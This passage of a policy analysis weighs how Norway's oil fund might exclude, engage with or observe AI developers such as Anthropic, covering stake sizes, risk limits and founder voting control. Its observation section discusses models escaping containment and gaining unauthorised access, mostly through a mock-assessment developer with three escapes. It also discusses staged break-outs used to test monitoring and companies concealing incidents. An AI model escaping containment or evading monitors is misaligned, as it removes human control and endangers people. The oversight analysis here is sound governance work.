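| Amazon | Trains models, owns part of Anthropic | 315 | 1.4% |
| Broadcom | Designs chips | 232 | 1.0% |

Together these five stakes are worth about 2,000 billion kroner, nearly 9 percent of the fund. The fund also had a stake in Meta, another developer, worth about 22 billion dollars at the end of 2025, according to the *Norges Bank* page on the data site Equibles.

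These sums are very large for the fund but fairly small relative to the size of the companies. The fund owned 1.17 percent of Alphabet, 1.27 percent of Microsoft and 1.28 percent of Nvidia, according to Business Today's *Norway Wealth Fund Posts Record US$184 Billion Profit In First Half* (2026). It could not become a dominant owner, because it may hold at most 10 percent of the voting shares in any company except a listed property company.

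Most of these stakes reflect the fund's benchmark rather than its managers' choices. *Rapport 2025*, by the expert council that advises the finance ministry on the fund's strategy, cites research finding that the benchmark explains more than 99.5 percent of the variation in the fund's returns. As the largest technology companies grew, so did the fund's holdings in them. Technology made up 28.5 percent of the fund's equity holdings at the end of 2025, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Statens pensjonsfond utland Årsrapport 2025*.

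### What one exclusion would cost

Caterpillar, whose exclusion caused so much trouble, made up about 0.12 percent of the fund at the end of 2024. Alphabet's portion is roughly eighteen times as large. If the fund excluded Alphabet and its shares then returned 10 percentage points more than the fund's other investments over a year, Norway would miss out on about 50 billion kroner, though it would be better off by the same amount if they returned 10 points less.

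Under the interim guidelines, the bank can't exclude companies, but it can still sell its holdings in them. LO reports that the bank sold out of 58 companies in 2025 because of financial risks related to the environment, society or corporate governance, and that it doesn't name these companies and sells only fairly small holdings this way. The holdings are small because the bank must keep the fund's relative volatility, the typical yearly gap between its return and the benchmark's, below 1.25 percentage points. At the end of 2025, the bank expected a gap of 0.37 points.

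For a rough estimate of how much room that leaves, suppose Alphabet's return typically differs from the rest of the benchmark's by 25 percentage points a year. Selling a holding worth 2.2 percent of the fund would then create a typical gap of 0.022 × 25, or 0.55 points. If this gap were unrelated to the bank's other bets, the total would be √(0.37² + 0.55²), or about 0.66 points, well within the limit. The bank could therefore sell one very large developer, but this would use up room it would rather keep for trying to beat the market. Selling Alphabet, Microsoft and Amazon together could create a gap of 1.28 points if their returns moved together, which would exceed the limit by itself.

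A formal exclusion would remove this obstacle because it also changes the benchmark. That seems more honest than asking the bank's managers to hide an ethical decision among their ordinary trades.

### Does size buy an exemption?

Critics of the engagement-first approach fear that the largest companies will never face exclusion. LO's report rejected size as a reason not to exclude a company in May 2026, before the Gjedrem committee had finished. It accepts that a fund required to follow a global index has a real problem. But the UN and OECD standards for responsible business, which the fund's mandate refers to, make no exception for index investors or for whole categories of company. Under these standards, a small stake limits what an investor can achieve but does not reduce its responsibility.

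On this view, an investor should normally start by talking to the company, as the committee proposes, but companies take these talks seriously partly because the investor can sell its shares. The UN's working group on business and human rights wrote to the Norwegian authorities in March 2026 that removing the option to sell shares in companies that breach international norms was incompatible with the UN principles.

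The committee's proposal would formally meet the UN's objection, since Norges Bank would regain the power to exclude companies. But critics worry that the bank could still exempt Microsoft in practice, without any written exemption in the guidelines, if it kept concluding that its talks with the company were making progress and the Council's assessment of the company stayed private.

It is not obvious that size should count in a company's favour. Suppose the fund owns 1 billion kroner of shares in a small company and 500 billion in a large one, and both make the same proportion of their profit from the same kind of wrong. Excluding the large company could cost the fund 500 times as much, but the fund is also taking 500 times as much profit from the wrong. If its duty is to avoid sharing in wrongdoing, as the Graver committee thought, the reason to exclude a company grows along with the cost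 of excluding it.

A defender of the committee can reply that the risk of excluding a company grows faster than the size of the holding. Investors commonly measure risk by the square of the gap from the benchmark. By that measure, excluding one company worth 2 percent of the fund is twenty times as risky as excluding twenty unrelated companies worth 0.1 percent each. A large company's home government is also more likely to retaliate. These are good reasons for the bank to be very sure of its evidence before it excludes a very large company, but they do not justify a higher threshold for gross wrongdoing. Until November 2025, the Council made its ethical assessments independently of financial and political considerations and applied the same threshold to a cement producer and to Walmart.

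Heavy concentration in one sector can also be a reason to own less of it. In *Rapport 2025*, Ulltveit-Moe, Andreassen and Dahlquist (2026) recommend giving priority to monitoring how much the fund has in each sector. They don't suggest excluding any company, and they warn that restrictions on what the fund may own can raise its risk without raising its expected return. But a fund with more than a quarter of its equity portfolio in technology would lose heavily if the AI boom ended, and selling its shares in one of the largest technology companies would slightly reduce that loss.

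LO's report also compares the fund with other large Norwegian investors and finds its exclusions moderate. The fear that the fund would exclude too many companies therefore seems exaggerated to LO. The comparison is less reassuring about very large companies, because excluding even one of them has a much greater effect than the number of exclusions suggests.

### Anthropic is listed, OpenAI is not

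Until recently the fund could own the specialist AI developers only through other companies. According to Ulltveit-Moe and colleagues, it may buy only shares listed on regulated and recognised exchanges, tradable debt, property and renewable energy infrastructure. OpenAI is still private, so the fund can't buy its shares, though it could in principle buy tradable bonds if OpenAI issued any. For now the fund has a small indirect interest in OpenAI through Microsoft. Excluding OpenAI would therefore have little effect on the fund's holdings, even though much of the published evidence about AI incidents concerns that company.

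Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, had already gone public in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The fund can now buy shares in both companies. It took part in 100 stock-market listings in 2025, so it may well have bought Anthropic shares on the first day. Even if it did not, it will own them almost automatically once they enter the broad indices behind its benchmark.

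The holding would probably start small. Anthropic sold about 980 million shares, roughly 7 percent of the company, and most earlier owners have agreed not to sell for up to 180 days or longer. Broad indices usually count only the shares that investors can freely trade. At the opening price of 111.50 dollars, 1.5 percent of the shares sold (the fund's average stake in listed companies) would be worth about 1.6 billion dollars. The same percentage of the whole company would be worth about 22 billion. As more shares become freely tradable, the fund's stake could grow substantially without anyone in Oslo deciding to invest more in frontier AI. Norway could decide whether the fund should own the company much more cheaply while the holding is still small.

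A new listing also weakens the usual objection that a company gets no money when investors trade its shares. Nearly all the shares in Anthropic's offering were new, and the company expected to receive about $79.4 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. An investor that bought in the offering helped pay for the company's next models.

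Refusing to buy would not have stopped the sale, because demand was so strong that Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares. A refusal could matter more later. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. If its revenue doesn't grow fast enough to cover the gap, it will have to go back to investors or lenders. A large fund could then ask for specific safety commitments before investing new money, and the company would have more reason to listen than on an ordinary trading day.

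Excluding only Anthropic would also leave the fund with a share of Anthropic's profits. Amazon and Google each own a stake in the company worth more than 100 billion dollars at the offering price. The fund owns 1.17 percent of Alphabet, Google's parent, which gives it an indirect interest in Anthropic worth more than a billion dollars. The Council would have to decide whether owning a minority stake in a developer, and supplying it with computing power, counts as contributing to what the developer does.

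### Votes that cannot win

A shareholder who wants to change a company can vote against directors or support other shareholders' proposals. At several AI developers, these votes can't succeed unless the founders agree. Anthropic's seven co-founders together control 50.1 percent of the votes through a special share. Another special share lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission, elect four of the seven directors. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Alphabet's two founders have about half of the votes at Alphabet. Microsoft and Amazon have no such arrangement, so the fund's votes count for more there.

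At Anthropic, even a proposal that won 60 percent of the votes not held by the founders would get only about 30 percent of the total. It could still embarrass the board, and a company that must raise more money has some reason to care what its other shareholders think. But a fund that votes at such a company can only hope to persuade it.

Founder control can also protect safety. Ordinary shareholders can't force Anthropic to slow down, but they also can't force it to release a model early or cut its spending on safety research. Whether this is good for the public depends on the founders and the trust. An investor who trusts them may be willing to own shares without real power, but one who doesn't has much less reason to choose engagement over exclusion, because buying the shares means giving up the usual ways of putting pressure on a board.

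The fund's conversations with companies may matter more than its votes. Norges Bank can ask for a meeting with almost any board in the world, and it could send the same written questions about containment, outside testing and pauses to every developer it owns shares in. If it published the answers, investors could compare them. Refusing to answer would mainly hurt a company's reputation, but that might matter to developers that compete for staff and customers partly on their reputation for safety.

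### How the fund could observe a developer

The interim guidelines do not allow observation. If the Storting brought it back, the fund could put under observation a listed developer that has had several containment failures but is working on its safeguards. The fund would keep its shares while the Council checked whether the work succeeded.

The Council should watch things that an outsider can verify and that a company could not easily improve by publishing a better policy.

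| What to watch | Grounds for release | Grounds for exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes and unauthorised access | No serious incident for two years, including with a major new model | Another serious incident with a cause the company said it had fixed |
| Monitoring | Outsiders' planted tests show that it catches most problems | The company refuses such tests, or misses most of them and doesn't improve |
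| Release decisions | The company delays models that fail its own safety tests | It releases a model that failed, without fixing the problem |
| Safety policy | It sets clear conditions for a pause and keeps to them | It removes a condition just as a model is about to meet it |
| Outside evaluators | They can choose their tests and publish the results | The company ends their access after a bad result |

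A simple count of incidents makes careless companies look safer than they are, because they miss more of their incidents. The planted tests would help to correct this. Outside testers could stage harmless break-outs without warning the staff who watch for them. If the monitoring caught eight out of ten staged break-outs, and the company reported four real incidents in a year, the true number would probably be about five. This assumes that real incidents are as easy to notice as staged ones, but they may be harder.

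The third row could draw on a company's own promises. On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei promised that the company would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and under human control. He added that it would not bend to business or political pressure. The promise is hard to test because Anthropic decides how long is necessary. An observer could ask the company to write down, before each large training run, which results would make it stop, and could then check whether it stopped.

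The Council could also monitor lawsuits against developers. Moran mentions one in which a coalition of advocacy groups accuses Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. The accusation is not itself evidence, and the parties could settle before a court rules on the facts, as Unocal did over the pipeline in Burma. But a lawsuit may make public internal documents that the Council has no power to demand.

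The normal four-year observation period is too long for AI, since a developer may replace its models several times before it ends, but a few months would be too short to show anything. The invented developer in the mock assessment had three escapes in eighteen months, or two a year. If nothing had improved and escapes happened independently at that rate, it would still have a 14 percent chance of going one year without an escape, but only about a 2 percent chance of going two. Two years without an escape would therefore be fairly strong evidence that something had changed, and the Council could review the case every six months during that time.

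The record would have to include a major new model, because safeguards that worked for one generation may not work for the next. Two years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence of how likely one was. If the chance were 1 in 1,000 a year, a company would get through two years without one 99.8 percent of the time, whether or not it had fixed anything. Release from observation could therefore show, at most, that the company had become more careful.

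Some events should end the observation without waiting for the next review. If a model escaped and injured people, or if the company was found to have concealed a serious incident, the Council would already know that the safeguards were inadequate. Norges Bank would need to decide beforehand how quickly it could act. The Gjedrem committee wants the bank to rehearse its response to a conflict that turns into war, and the bank could rehearse for an AI emergency in the same way.

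Secrecy would be a problem with such a large listed company. To judge the safeguards, the Council might need test results that the developer has not published. If those results could move the share price, they might count as inside information, which matters because Norges Bank trades in the shares. The Council could give the bank only its conclusion, but even that might affect the price. The old, public procedure at least gave all investors the same information at the same time.
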